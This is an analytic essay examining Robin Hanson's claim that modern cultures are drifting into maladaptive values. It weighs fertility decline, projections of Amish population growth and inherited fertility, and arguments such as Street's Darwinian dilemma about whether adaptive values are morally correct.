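In Hanson's account, a peasant culture was a village and its surroundings, perhaps a thousand people who largely supported themselves. Empires taxed and conscripted them but cared little how they lived. Neighbours would soon absorb a village that adopted a harmful custom. In the nineteenth century, states turned peasants into citizens, often by force, with a common language, common measures and a national market. In the last century, the cultures of the world's elites merged as well. Hanson says the ambitious young people he meets, wherever they come from, are eager to show that they would fit into any international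 organisation.

Hanson considers most of the visible diversity in modern societies shallow. He borrows from the literary scholar Stanley Fish the idea of boutique multiculturalism, which welcomes foreign food, clothes and holidays but not foreign views of family or gender. Fans of *Star Wars* and fans of *Star Trek* live in much the same way, so they will prosper or decline together. If Harry Potter fans all took a vow of celibacy, that difference would matter because it would affect how many children they had. Political and religious groups within modern societies do differ in how they marry and how many children they have. Hanson did not measure variety, and when Ivan asked for an index, he replied that the hard part would be weighting the different dimensions.

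He also told Ivan that a generous count might find ten deep cultures, and that this is still far fewer than hundreds of thousands. That is true, but the difference between ten cultures and one matters more than he suggests. Under the takeover formula from population genetics, a new norm that puts a society at a 20% disadvantage has a 0.9% chance of taking over ten equal societies, compared with 10% for a norm with no effect. With two societies the chances are 40% and 50%, so selection gives little protection against the harmful norm. The amount of protection therefore depends heavily on whether China, India, the Muslim world and the West are separate cultures in the relevant sense, and the remark about young professionals does little to settle that.

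Hanson's count of independent villages in 1700 may be too high for the norms that matter most. He mentions Christianity as a possible exception, but it is a very large one. Thousands of villages learned their rules about marriage from one church, so their marriage norms were not independent. His count is more plausible for customs that may have varied between villages, such as how they shared pasture or settled quarrels.

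The third condition is harder to judge. Hanson uses the doubling time of the world economy to measure how quickly culture has to adapt. It has fallen from about 1,000 years to less than 20, so he says that the pace has increased by a factor of 50. If a value follows a moving target, the gap between them becomes fifty times as large when the target moves fifty times as fast, and five hundred times as large if the pull toward the target also falls to a tenth. But economic growth does not move every target. Moving from farms to cities, and from factories to offices, surely changed which norms about education and family size were adaptive, but keeping promises was useful in 1700 and still is.

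### Activists, students and abstract ideals

Hanson says that for most of history, people tried to do things as their parents had, and change accumulated without anyone noticing. He dates the break from this pattern to about 1900. In *Betrayed By Culture*, he says the modernists shared a feeling that they could not trust the culture they had inherited and had to look for replacements. High schools and universities then brought young people together for years at a time, and youth movements became a main channel of cultural change. According to his own surveys, the young win at least three-quarters of their cultural conflicts with the old.

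Deliberate change would speed up adaptation if reformers looked for the places where their society was failing to adapt. Hanson argues that they respond to other cues, so their changes are close to random with respect to adaptation. Ivan found much of the argument convincing but was less sure that all this was an accident. In his later *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he observes that every plausible remedy seems to run into some barrier of law or taste, and he suspects "enemy action". Hanson had already resisted that reading in the interview. He said that each side of a culture war blames the other's bad motives, but the process that picks the winner is unreliable whichever side wins.

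Hanson uses "drift" for cultural changes caused by chance, psychology or reasons. A reform that won because its supporters had a good argument counts as drift unless it also helped the society survive. So evidence for his claim that selection drives few of these changes does not support his separate claim that reason drives few of them.

Another post, *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, adds a mechanism in which activists play a smaller role. Modern people are less willing to follow a ritual without knowing its purpose, and they prefer broad ideals to detailed rules. Broad ideals suit a changing world, where detailed rules go out of date. But people can't observe an ideal directly, so they have to infer it from behavior, which takes much more guesswork than copying a ritual. A child who sees her mother return a lost wallet might infer that one should be honest, or kind to strangers, or careful about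 one's reputation. The next generation then has to guess again from what she does.

Hanson acknowledges that such errors would partly cancel if people learned from many independent examples, but he thinks people often learn from the same few films, songs and historical events. Drift in the strict sense could then matter even in a civilization of billions. Hanson also grants that culture might have done even worse in a fast-changing world if it had kept to detailed rules.

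### Was selection ever fast enough?

Hanson's account of 1700 requires that harmful norms destroyed societies, and did so quickly enough to matter. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, treated this kind of question as an empirical one and looked at the extinction of groups in New Guinea. Extinction rates are so important because they set the speed of the whole process. Suppose that societies with a better norm die out less often than the rest, and that survivors take over the empty land in proportion to their numbers. In each generation, the ratio of better to worse societies is multiplied by the ratio of their survival rates. With generations of 25 years, and with rates chosen only for illustration, the better norm spreads as follows:

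| Extinction per generation with the better norm | Extinction per generation with the worse norm | Time for the better norm to rise from 10% to 90% of societies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 11,000 years |
| 5% | 10% | about 2,000 years |
| 10% | 30% | about 440 years |

On these numbers, selection between societies was slow even when it worked. If circumstances changed appreciably every thousand years, as Hanson says, selection could replace a norm in time only if that norm tripled a society's already high risk of extinction.

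Hanson has a good answer, because he relies on selection to prevent decay, which is easier than spreading a new norm. In the second row, the worse norm lowers survival by about 5%. If 1% of sound societies adopted it each generation, its share would settle at about 19%, so most societies would keep the sound norm indefinitely. Selection that is far too slow to spread a new norm within a millennium can therefore still protect an old one. This protection fails only when societies adopt worse norms more often or the survival penalty shrinks, which Hanson thinks has happened.

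But past misery is a poor measure of that penalty, because norms are selected only when they cause differences in survival. If a plague destroys half of all villages whatever their customs, the ratio of good customs to bad ones stays the same on average. The same is true of a famine that follows the weather, or an army that burns every village on its route. Hanson cites war, famine and plague as evidence of strong selection, but they show only that many societies were at risk. There is less of all three today, so selection is probably weaker too. How much weaker depends on how often a village's own norms determined whether it survived, which Hanson doesn't estimate.

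Societies can also copy a successful neighbour, which is much faster than selection through deaths. Hanson told Ivan that liberal norms probably spread this way in recent centuries, because the most successful societies were very liberal and the others were afraid of being left behind. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Ivan similarly suggests that governments around the world decided to copy the British in the nineteenth century. Both stories describe selection between societies during the period when Hanson says selection was collapsing. In *Hanson-Caplan*, Hanson's colleague Caplan introduces a recorded conversation between the two economists, and one of his readers understood him to assume that Western culture is winning because it is better.

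Hanson replies in *Our Big Oops* that people still copy the world's elites, but that the status markers they use to choose whom to copy are themselves going wrong. This worry is reasonable once everyone imitates the same elite, because no rival is left whose success could reveal the elite's mistakes. It is less convincing while several powers still compete, because a government that loses a war or falls far behind in technology has a strong reason to look abroad for something better.

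Groups that copy a more successful group can also copy the wrong things. Santana, Patel and colleagues (2016) note that less successful groups typically adopt only some of a more successful group's traits, and that group selection may not explain why they choose one trait over another. They discuss religious syncretism, in which people combine elements of two faiths. A country that envied British power might have copied Britain's factories and courts, or only its clothing.

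Selection between societies was also never the only process shaping norms. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) consider selection among tribes an important part of human evolution, but argue that it can't by itself account for human cooperation, because there is much conflict within tribes and because people also cooperate on a far larger scale. If other processes helped build past norms, some of them may still be at work now that selection has weakened.

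### Random walks and the return of the forager

*Our Big Oops* describes two ways in which culture could become maladaptive. It could take a random walk away from behaviour that used to be adaptive, or it could return predictably to dispositions that selection had suppressed. Hanson supposes that culture once moved people away from natural laziness, selfishness and concern with the present. He also thinks that selection turned foragers into farmers, and that people have been returning to forager ways as the pressure eased. This would explain why modern societies have more travel, leisure, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, dominance, self-control, work and religion. It would also help explain why they have fewer children.

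The second process has a direction, so it is drift only in Hanson's sense. The word also has a technical meaning in the mathematics of random processes, where the "drift" of a quantity is the predictable part of its motion. Hanson has told critics that he uses the word in its everyday sense, in which a leaf drifts down a stream even though the current always carries it the same way. On The Jim Rutt Show, he uses "drift" for any change that neither follows a program nor comes from selection.

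That definition creates a problem for the forager claim. By a program, Hanson means a response that evolved long ago because it worked, and he suggests that humans may have programs for reacting to crowding, wealth or poverty. If people become more relaxed and less obedient whenever food is plentiful and enemies are far away, that could be such a program too. It would then fall outside his definition of drift, and there would be some reason to think it adaptive. Hanson could answer that a response that suited foragers during a good season may be ruinous when good conditions last for two hundred years. This seems right, but the problem would then be an old instinct in a new environment, and it would arise even in a world with many separate cultures if they were all rich.

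Some items on Hanson's list may not involve any change of values. People travel more because trains and aeroplanes made travel cheap, and contraception removed one of the main practical reasons for chastity. A farmer's wife of 1700, given a modern income and modern medicine, might have lived much like her descendants without any change in her values. Showing that values had reverted would require comparing people who face the same prices and risks but grew up in different periods or cultures. Hanson presents the reversion as plausible and does not claim to have made that comparison.

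If many rich societies were isolated from one another, random walks would take them in different directions, while a pull toward forager life would take them all the same way. This is hard to test if, as Hanson assumes, the world's elites share one culture. Their history is then a single case, and even a random walk would look like a common trend because every country would follow the same path. Reversion explains better than chance why so many cultural trends lower births at once. But Hanson picked those trends because they lower births, which makes their agreement weaker evidence for reversion.

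## Do falling birth rates show that values have drifted?

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson names fertility as the most plausible case of drift into maladaptive culture, ahead of mental illness, drug addiction and overspending on education and medicine. It is also the easiest case to check. Whether a country has too many regulations is debatable, but a population that never has enough children to replace itself will disappear, so its norms about children are maladaptive by definition.

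Women had 2.2 births on average in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990 and about 5 in the 1960s, according to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025). A population with low mortality and no migration needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. Fertility is below 2.1 in 55% of countries and areas, which hold more than two-thirds of the world's people, and below 1.0 in China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine. In the United States, it fell from 2.12 in 2007 to 1.63 in 2024, according to the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Demographic Headwinds* (2026). The UN expects the world average to reach 2.1 in 2050; a decade ago, it expected this to happen in 2073. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think humanity is probably below replacement already, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026).

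Annual birth rates can mislead, because women who postpone having children lower this year's births even if they have just as many in the end. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, therefore looked at how many children each cohort of women had over their lifetimes. This number has fallen too, partly because more women have no children and partly because mothers have fewer. It has not recovered in the places where it has fallen low.

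### Costs, contraceptives, relatives and status

The standard economic explanation is that children have become more expensive. A woman who could earn a good salary gives up more income by staying at home, and parents who want their children to do well must pay for longer schooling, so they have fewer children and spend more on each. On this account, births should fall as women's education and wages rise, even if people's values stay the same. Evidence from Latin America fits this explanation quite well. Calles and Vogl (2026) followed women born between the 1920s and the 1970s in 17 countries in the region, and found that women's education and the move out of farming were the strongest predictors of smaller families.

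The recent fall fits that explanation less well. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that it has happened mainly outside the rich countries and among women with less money and schooling, whose time should have risen in price the least. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* concludes that short-term changes in income or prices can't explain the decline in rich countries either. Singapore has committed almost S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026, but its fertility fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade, according to bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. This is limited evidence against explanations based on cost, since even a generous grant may cover only a small part of what a child costs.

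If better contraception alone explained falling birth rates, it would eliminate unwanted births, and fertility would then stop falling at the number of children people want. But the United Nations says that people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they want. In a UN survey of 14,000 people in 14 countries, described in Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis*, most thought two or three children ideal, and nearly one in five expected to have fewer than they would like. Contraception made very small families possible, but it doesn't explain why people have fewer children than they want.

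These answers also make it less clear that values have changed. If people still want two or three children, the problem might be housing, work or the lack of a partner. However, telling an interviewer that two children would be ideal doesn't commit anyone to having them, and someone can sincerely want a second child while wanting other things more. Kearney and Levine (2026), in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, favour an explanation of this kind, "shifting priorities", in which adults now weigh parenthood against many other ways of living a meaningful life. This would be a change in values even if people's ideal family size stayed the same.

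Lesley Newson and Peter Richerson suggest that priorities might shift because people hear less from their relatives, who have a stake in whether they have children and tend to encourage it. When people move to towns, stay at school longer and work for strangers, they hear more from people with no such stake, and norms slowly move away from large families. Hanson attributes the shift to people copying those with high status, which now comes more from a long education and a career than from early parenthood.

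Both accounts predict that small families will spread to poorer countries and less educated women as they become better connected to the rest of the world, so the recent pattern isn't evidence for one over the other. The accounts differ on what would happen if prestigious people began to have more children. Others should follow if status is the cause of small families, but not if the cause is the loss of contact with relatives. This may soon be testable, because American Affairs reports that in the United States and several other countries the richest and poorest families now come closest to having the number of children they want, while middle-income families fall short.

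### Does the explanation need weak selection?

Any of these causes can start to lower births even if selection has not weakened. Schooling can become expensive, and a contraceptive pill can go on sale, while states compete fiercely. People can also copy harmful norms without peace and wealth. Boyd and Richerson argue in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness* that people can benefit from culture only by accepting most of what those around them do, and that this credulity always lets some maladaptive beliefs spread.

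Weak selection might still explain why nothing has corrected the fall, but fertility is an odd test case. Peace and medicine make it safer for a society to have bad courts or careless farmers, but they don't reduce the penalty for having few children. If couples have two children in one society and four in another, and nearly all the children survive, the first society halves in size relative to the second every generation. In the simple model where societies drift into a harmful norm at a rate u and the norm reduces their relative size by a fraction s each generation, s is about 0.5, five times the larger of the two penalties in the earlier example.

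The value of u has been extraordinarily high. Of the countries and areas where women had an average of four or more children in 1994, a third had fallen below 2.1 by 2024, roughly one generation later, according to the United Nations. With u at a third and s at a half, the low-fertility norm would settle at two-thirds of the total, even ignoring countries where fertility fell but stayed above 2.1. The estimate is crude, since it treats countries as equal and leaves out child mortality, but it suggests that norms about children changed too fast for even severe selection to keep up. Of Hanson's four conditions, rapid change from within and the loss of variety therefore look more important here than the loss of selection. Hanson could reply that a shrinking society once risked conquest by its more numerous neighbours, which would have removed it much sooner than a difference in births can.

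### The Amish in the year 2310

Differences in birth rates do eventually change which cultures dominate, and Hanson expects this to happen. In *Our Big Oops* he projects that small, insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish in North America and Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jews, would dominate the world within a few centuries if they kept doubling every twenty years. He compares them to the early Christians, who by his account took over the Roman Empire by growing this fast for three centuries.

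Isegoria's *The Amish have been breeding themselves for plainness* (2022) quotes an estimate of 177,910 Amish in 2000 and 373,620 in 2022, which means the population doubled in slightly under 21 years. If it continued to double every 20 years, there would be about 12 million Amish in 2122 and 383 million in 2222. They would reach 8 billion, roughly today's world population, around 2310.

The projection depends on how many children stay. Let F be the number of children who reach adulthood per adult, which is half the number per couple, and let p be the share who remain in the group. Each generation is then F × p times as large as the one before. About 85% of young Amish join the church, so if a generation lasts 25 years, doubling every 20 years requires F to be about 2.8, or 5.6 children per couple. This agrees with the estimate's "five or more". The table keeps F at 2.8 and changes only the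 share who leave:

| Share of children who leave | Growth per generation | Doubling time | Time to grow from 373,620 to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | × 2.38 | 20 years | about 290 years |
| 25% | × 2.10 | 23 years | about 340 years |
| 40% | × 1.68 | 33 years | about 480 years |
| 50% | × 1.40 | 52 years | about 740 years |
| 60% | × 1.12 | 153 years | about 2,200 years |
| 70% | × 0.84 | never (shrinks) | never |

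Departure rates would have to rise a great deal to prevent the takeover, but among the Amish they have fallen from 18–24% in the past to 10–15% recently, according to figures cited in *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*.

Smaller families could more easily prevent the takeover. With 15% leaving, a couple needs only about 2.35 children for the group to hold its size, but if couples had three instead of 5.6, the takeover would take about a thousand years. Other religious Americans have already moved in that direction. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, report that family size fell by about 20% between women born in the 1940s and women born in the 1970s, among both religious and nonreligious women. If Amish families shrank by 20% each generation, the group would stop growing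 within about a century, at roughly 1.3 million people.

Nobody knows whether high-fertility groups will keep their norms as they grow. The Amish have kept having large families for generations while surrounded by people with small ones, which is good evidence that their norms are durable. But they have always been a tiny minority in a rich country that others defend and largely run. A group that depends on its neighbours can't keep all its habits once it outnumbers them. The Haredim show how this problem could begin. American Affairs notes that their growth already strains Israel's public finances, because Haredi men are less likely than average to work.

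### Can inherited differences reverse the decline?

A population need not contain any group like the Amish for selection to raise its fertility. If people from large families tend to have large families themselves, for whatever reason, each generation will contain more of them. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, added this effect to the UN's projection method. For countries that had completed the fall to low fertility, the UN assumed that fertility would hover around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this with an equation that animal breeders use, which in its simplest form is:

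Δf = h²(θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, Δf is its change over one generation, and θ is the number of children in the average child's family. The heritability h² is the share of the variation in family size that comes from genes. θ is larger than f whenever families differ in size. If one woman has one child and another has three, the average woman has two children. But three of the four children grew up in the larger family, so the average child comes from a family with 2.5 children.

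Collins and Page set h² at 0.3, the middle of the range found in studies of twins and families. They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, for which θ is exactly one more than f. Fertility in these countries therefore rises by about 0.3 children per generation, whatever its level. In their median projection, world fertility is 2.21 by the end of the century, compared with 1.82 under the UN's assumption, and Europe's is 2.46 rather than 1.83.

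This is a strong result to get from one equation, and Arenberg and colleagues point out that it conflicts with the last half-century, when fertility in rich countries did not keep rising. The equation has no term for cultural change that makes everyone want fewer children. Fertility fell in 46 of the 48 mostly poorer countries that Arenberg and colleagues examined, and in all 16 groups into which they divided Indian women by region, religion, education, and urban or rural residence. If even the most fertile groups end up below replacement, selection among groups only slows the decline.

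Their second point, which underlies the Amish table, is that a high-fertility group shrinks if F × p is below 1 and nobody joins from outside. It can shrink even with converts. In their example, women of the high type have 1.2 daughters on average, 80% of whom stay high, while women of the low type have 0.33, a quarter of whom switch to high. Although fertility runs strongly in families here, the population eventually shrinks by about 1.3% per generation. If 85% stayed high, it would grow by almost 4%. The outcome therefore depends on retention rates that nobody can forecast to within five percentage points.

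*Composition Beats Collapse* (Galiani and Sosa, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion with a model in which parents choose how many children to have and how hard to work at passing on their traditions. After calibrating the model to American and world data, Galiani and Sosa find that groups with high fertility and high retention gain share until the total population grows, and that Muslims become the largest religious tradition within ten generations. This result holds only if the differences between groups last. In India, at least, fertility has been falling among Muslims as well as everyone else.

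Hanson doubts that selection will raise fertility soon. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he finds it suspicious that nobody saw such an effect during the long decline of Greece and Rome, or over the last few centuries of falling births. Studies that Collins and Page review suggest a possible answer. Among Danish women, the heritability of family size was close to zero before fertility began to fall and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during the fall, so selection may have had little to act on until recently. One of the two researchers also replied to Hanson that anyone who predicts a long cultural decline must explain how culture keeps overcoming an effect that accumulates. A model by Kolk and colleagues suggests that people would have to keep inventing new low-fertility ways of life. Each one spreads quickly, but people who prefer children anyway gradually become more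 common, and births recover unless another appears.

For the next century, the record of cohorts whose fertility never recovered seems a better guide than the models of inheritance. Over much longer periods, a single group with F × p reliably above 1 would be enough for a recovery. Even the Amish who lose 60% of their children in each generation would reach 8 billion in 2,200 years, less than a quarter of MacAskill's ten thousand. A protected reflection period would therefore still involve selection unless births were also controlled. This selection favours parents whose children ignore outsiders as much as it favours parents who want many children. Hanson doesn't expect it to cure drift. He thinks the new majority would also become rich and peaceful and begin to drift, unless it was better at limiting change or preserving variety.

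### A change with a direction

Falling birth rates are poor evidence for drift in the strict sense of random change. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick separated a trend common to 236 countries from each country's own trend, and 219 of the national trends were downward. If values about children were changing at random and independently in each country, about half of those trends should have been upward. Countries do copy one another, so they are not 236 independent cases, but steady pressure from costs, contraceptives or changes in whom people associate with explains the pattern more easily than chance does.

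The fall in birth rates fits drift in Hanson's sense better, because people evidently didn't move away from large families out of concern for their societies' survival. But his sense also covers changes that people make for good reasons. A woman who has one child because she wants to be a surgeon, or because she remembers how eight pregnancies wore out her grandmother, may have thought about it carefully and may be right. If everyone chose as she did, the population would halve every generation. That would be a serious problem for the society and would give her grandchildren a reason to reconsider how many children to have, but it would not show that she was wrong about what makes a life go well.

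## Is drifting from adaptive values the same as drifting from correct ones?

Other maladaptive norms besides small families may also involve no moral mistake. When weaker selection between societies allows an adaptive value to be replaced, the change is a moral loss only if the old value was closer to the correct one than the new value is. Hanson and others have given reasons to think adaptive values are closer, but there are strong reasons to doubt it.

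### Lineages that disappear

Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that people have reason to want adaptive values even if they care about something else. "Maladaptive lineages go away," he writes, so anyone who hopes to achieve something through a long-term lineage should want that lineage to last. Suppose a religious order nurses the poor but forbids its members to marry or recruit. In a hundred years its members will all have died and its work will have ended, however good the nursing was.

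This argument gives people a reason to keep their lineage going as a means to whatever they value, much as anyone with a long project has a reason to eat. It doesn't show that the values best suited to survival are the correct ones. If a fair society and a society built on forced labour would both last, the argument gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

How adaptive a lineage has to be also depends on its rivals. Suppose it grows 1% less per generation than they do. After 400 generations, or about ten thousand years, its size relative to theirs will be about 1.8% of what it was (0.99^400). Under open competition, a lineage with even a small disadvantage eventually loses nearly all its influence. In a civilization without rivals, a lineage only has to avoid dying out. Hanson's argument is therefore weaker inside a protected reflection period than outside one, unless groups like the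 Amish keep outgrowing everyone else.

A lineage can also be adaptive without valuing survival for its own sake. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi, describes groups that compete hard for as long as they must and pursue their real aims once they are safe from rivals. Assadi traces the idea to the researcher Carl Shulman and says that Christiano developed it. While the contest lasts, such a group behaves like one that wants only growth, so selection favors neither over the other. Good values could survive competition this way, but so could terrible values held with equal patience, so the survival of either would be no evidence that it was correct. The strategy also requires people to give up comforts now for benefits far in the future, and to keep their original aims throughout, which they may forget over many generations of competition.

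### Do societies that reason badly fail?

Another argument for trusting selection is that it should favour societies that find out what is true, because a government that misjudges the harvest, the enemy's strength or the cause of an epidemic may not survive. If people apply the same habits of reasoning to ethics, selection indirectly improves their moral thinking too.

Some moral disagreements may also be disagreements about facts. Assadi imagines a socialist and a conservative who each hand out political literature to serve the public good. They may disagree mainly about how to solve social and economic problems, in which case better social science would bring them closer together. To that extent, a society that is good at learning facts will also reach better moral conclusions.

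*Considerations on Cultural Drift* reports that Hanson told Ivan his own sacred value of truth-seeking would very likely disappear as innovation fell and Malthusian pressures returned, with population growing until most people lived near subsistence. Ivan doubted this, because truth-seeking seems too useful to lose. They could both be right, about different truths. A poor farmer needs to know when to sow, but he gains nothing by learning whether his country's founding myth is false, and his neighbours may punish him for asking. If Hanson's forecast is right, selection will eventually remove a value he holds sacred, so he can hardly treat adaptive values as a guide to the correct ones, though he can still say that a lineage must be adaptive to achieve anything.

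If there are moral truths, a state may be able to survive without knowing them, just as it can survive while believing a false founding myth. A slaveholding state needs accurate beliefs about harvests, prices, weather and the chance of a revolt. Knowing that slavery is wrong would help it win a war only if slavery also weakened it, for example because slaves deserted to the enemy. When the victims of a wrong can't desert, rebel or refuse to work, selection doesn't favor states that recognize the wrong.

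### Futures that nobody chose

The strongest evidence against trusting selection comes from changes that competition forced on people. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food per acre than hunter-gatherers, so farming societies had more people and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were less well fed and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

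Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) extends the point to other historical trends. Nobody decided that states should grow more complex, that slavery should become common, or that social ranks and the division between men and women should become stricter. He concludes that no generation really gets to choose the future as long as there are strong competitive pressures or substantial random drift. Ending competition would not by itself give any generation that choice, since substantial drift alone is enough to prevent it.

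Garfinkel also doubts that new values caused these changes. In his account, technology and the economy changed and values largely followed, so it wasn't a greater acceptance of inequality or slavery that led people to take up farming. If so, the adaptive values changed too, and a farmer's adaptive view of slavery differed from a forager's. A fixed correct view of slavery could not have been equally close to both. The distance between adaptive and correct values therefore depends on technology, and they may be close in one century and far apart in the next. Even if Hanson is right that liberal societies were the most successful of the last two centuries, that does not show they will remain so when people work and fight with different tools.

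Selection may also leave some important moral questions undecided. A reader of Garfinkel's post points out that for centuries vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China, even southern China, where the climate and crops are more similar to India's. If animal suffering matters a great deal, this is a large moral difference, yet neither way of eating has driven out the other. Garfinkel agrees that such differences can be important and long-lasting, though he thinks technology matters more over long periods.

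Assadi's examples from the future are more extreme. Digital minds might be easy to copy and modify, and they might evolve to become better at their jobs. For this possibility he cites, among other works, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Competition might give these minds more joy in their work, or more fear of doing it badly. In the most extreme case, which Assadi takes from Bostrom's later work, they lose the ability to have conscious experiences because consciousness doesn't help them compete. Such a population would be very well adapted, but it would be worthless if only conscious experience has value. Similarly, settlers in space who used resources for anything except copying themselves and claiming more territory might gradually lose to those who didn't. Assadi admits that all this is highly speculative, and the examples illustrate how far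 adaptive values could diverge from correct ones rather than how likely they are to do so.

However, a future that nobody chose is not necessarily bad, and Assadi's definition leaves this open. He notes that most people today are rich, long-lived and literate compared with nearly everyone who has ever lived, even though competition produced much of the world they live in. The farming example can therefore support either view, depending on how one weighs thousands of years of poor health against modern prosperity. But most of that prosperity arrived in the last few centuries, when, on Hanson's account, selection between societies was collapsing, so selection can't explain all of it.

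Assadi accepts that goodness and competitive advantage may be related, and only denies that they match perfectly. He thinks an imperfect match could be enough to cause a disaster, because the best possible future may be many times better than a good one. The researcher Allan Dafoe uses the term "value erosion" for competition permanently leaving humanity with a small part of what it could have had. Assadi does not estimate how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

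### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), gives a general reason to doubt that selection leads to moral truth. She argues against realism about value, the view that some claims about what is good, or what people have reason to do, are true regardless of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after reflection.

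Street assumes that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. In her account, selection worked mainly on basic tendencies, such as an animal's urge to feed its young, and these tendencies later shaped people's considered judgments. If humans had evolved more like social insects, they might care intensely about the community and hardly at all about their own survival. She calls this account speculative and asks what would follow if it were roughly right.

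A realist then has to say how selection is related to moral truth. One option is that there is no relation. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. If there is no relation, most of the value judgments that selection gave us are probably false, because there are a vast number of possible ones.

One reply is that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but she argues that people can test a value only against the facts and their other values. If selection distorted all their values, it also distorted the ones they use for testing. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

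The realist can instead say that selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths, which Street calls the tracking account. She thinks the adaptive link account is much better. It holds that value judgments spread because of the behaviour they caused. Ancestors who thought they should care for their children did care for them, and so left more descendants, whether or not the judgment was true. This explanation needs no independent moral truths, and it is clear how it works. It is hard to see how failing to notice an independent moral truth could harm an animal in the way that failing to notice a fire could.

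The adaptive link account can also explain judgments that people now reject. For example, humans tend to think that members of other groups deserve worse treatment, which makes sense if this tendency once directed help toward relatives and others likely to return it. Someone who accepts the tracking account can't say that people came to make this judgment because it is true, unless they are willing to defend the judgment.

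Street writes about biological evolution, and Hanson about selection between societies. But she says the same dilemma arises for any cause that has influenced values widely enough, as long as the best explanation of its influence doesn't involve moral truth. Selection between societies seems to qualify, at least if it was as strong as Hanson believes. If people who keep promises find it easier to trade and raise armies, societies with a norm of keeping promises will spread, even if breaking promises is morally harmless. So if there are independent moral truths, a norm's spread is little evidence that it is correct.

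The long reflection would also be unreliable if moral truths are independent of people's attitudes and selection didn't track them. A civilization would begin it with mostly false values and spend ten thousand years testing them against one another. It might end with a consistent set that everyone accepted and still be wrong. Reflection would therefore do little to correct its values, even though losing selection would have done little harm.

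### Could selection have found moral truths anyway?

Street finds this scepticism implausible and concludes that realism is false. Some philosophers think realists can escape the dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account are flawed and that the account is less implausible than most people assume.

The account is easiest to believe if moral facts are a kind of natural fact. Suppose an act is wrong when it undermines the trust people need to live together. Our ancestors had good reason to notice such acts, just as they did fires. Societies that ignored wrongdoing would tend to collapse, so losing selection would mean losing a useful guide to what is wrong. Street objects that people would still need to know which natural facts are the moral ones, and that selection has influenced their opinions about that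 too. Creatures that had evolved like ants might be just as sure that wrongness meant harming the colony.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realism by arguing that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a certain normative claim is true, and the other side if it is false. Either way, he says, the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about moral knowledge. This may be a good defence of realism, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to trust the values they inherited, because that person needs to know whether the claim is true.

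Pain is perhaps the most promising example of a moral truth that selection helped people see. Animals that hated injury survived, and it seems they were right to hate it. Street replies that whether the example works depends on what pain is. If pain is just a kind of sensation, a patient who enjoyed it because of a drug would still have a reason to stop it, which is hard to believe. If a sensation counts as pain only when the creature having it dislikes it, its badness depends on the creature's attitude.

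A realist could accept that last point. Pain might be bad because the sufferer dislikes it, and still be bad whatever anyone believes about whether suffering matters. Reflection would then have at least one reliable starting point. But selection mostly led creatures to care about their own pain and that of their young, not the pain of strangers or of the animals they ate. So even in this favourable case, people would have to reason from the adaptive value to the correct one.

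### If correct values are those people would endorse

The problem changes if correct values are the ones people would endorse after good reflection. Street describes a view of this kind, on which a person has a reason to do something if she would still judge that she does in reflective equilibrium, after adjusting her judgments until they fitted the facts and one another. Selection supplied many of the attitudes she starts with, and the correct values are those that survive this reflection, so it is no coincidence that breaking a leg is both maladaptive and bad.

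People can still be wrong on this view. A man who thinks foreigners deserve worse treatment is mistaken if he would give up that opinion on reflection. Adaptive values are therefore the starting point, and the correct values are the ones people would hold after reflecting. Reflection might barely change how people feel about caring for their children, but greatly change the views of those who hate foreigners. People don't need continued selection to reason from the values it gave them.

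If correct values depend on people's attitudes, they can change when the attitudes do, which is awkward for anyone who fears drift. Street illustrates this with the philosopher Peter Railton's view that a person's own good is roughly what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. Suppose a long life is part of Ann's good because, if fully informed, she would want herself to want it. If her attitudes changed so much that she would no longer want this even with full information, a long life would stop being part of her good.

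The same could happen to a civilization. Suppose people today would, on full reflection, endorse large families and exploration. Their values then drift for two thousand years, until their descendants would, on equally full reflection, endorse solitude and contemplation. The descendants have made no mistake by their own standard, but their ancestors would think they had given up nearly everything worth having. The definition of correct values doesn't settle which standard to use unless both groups would reach the same conclusions.

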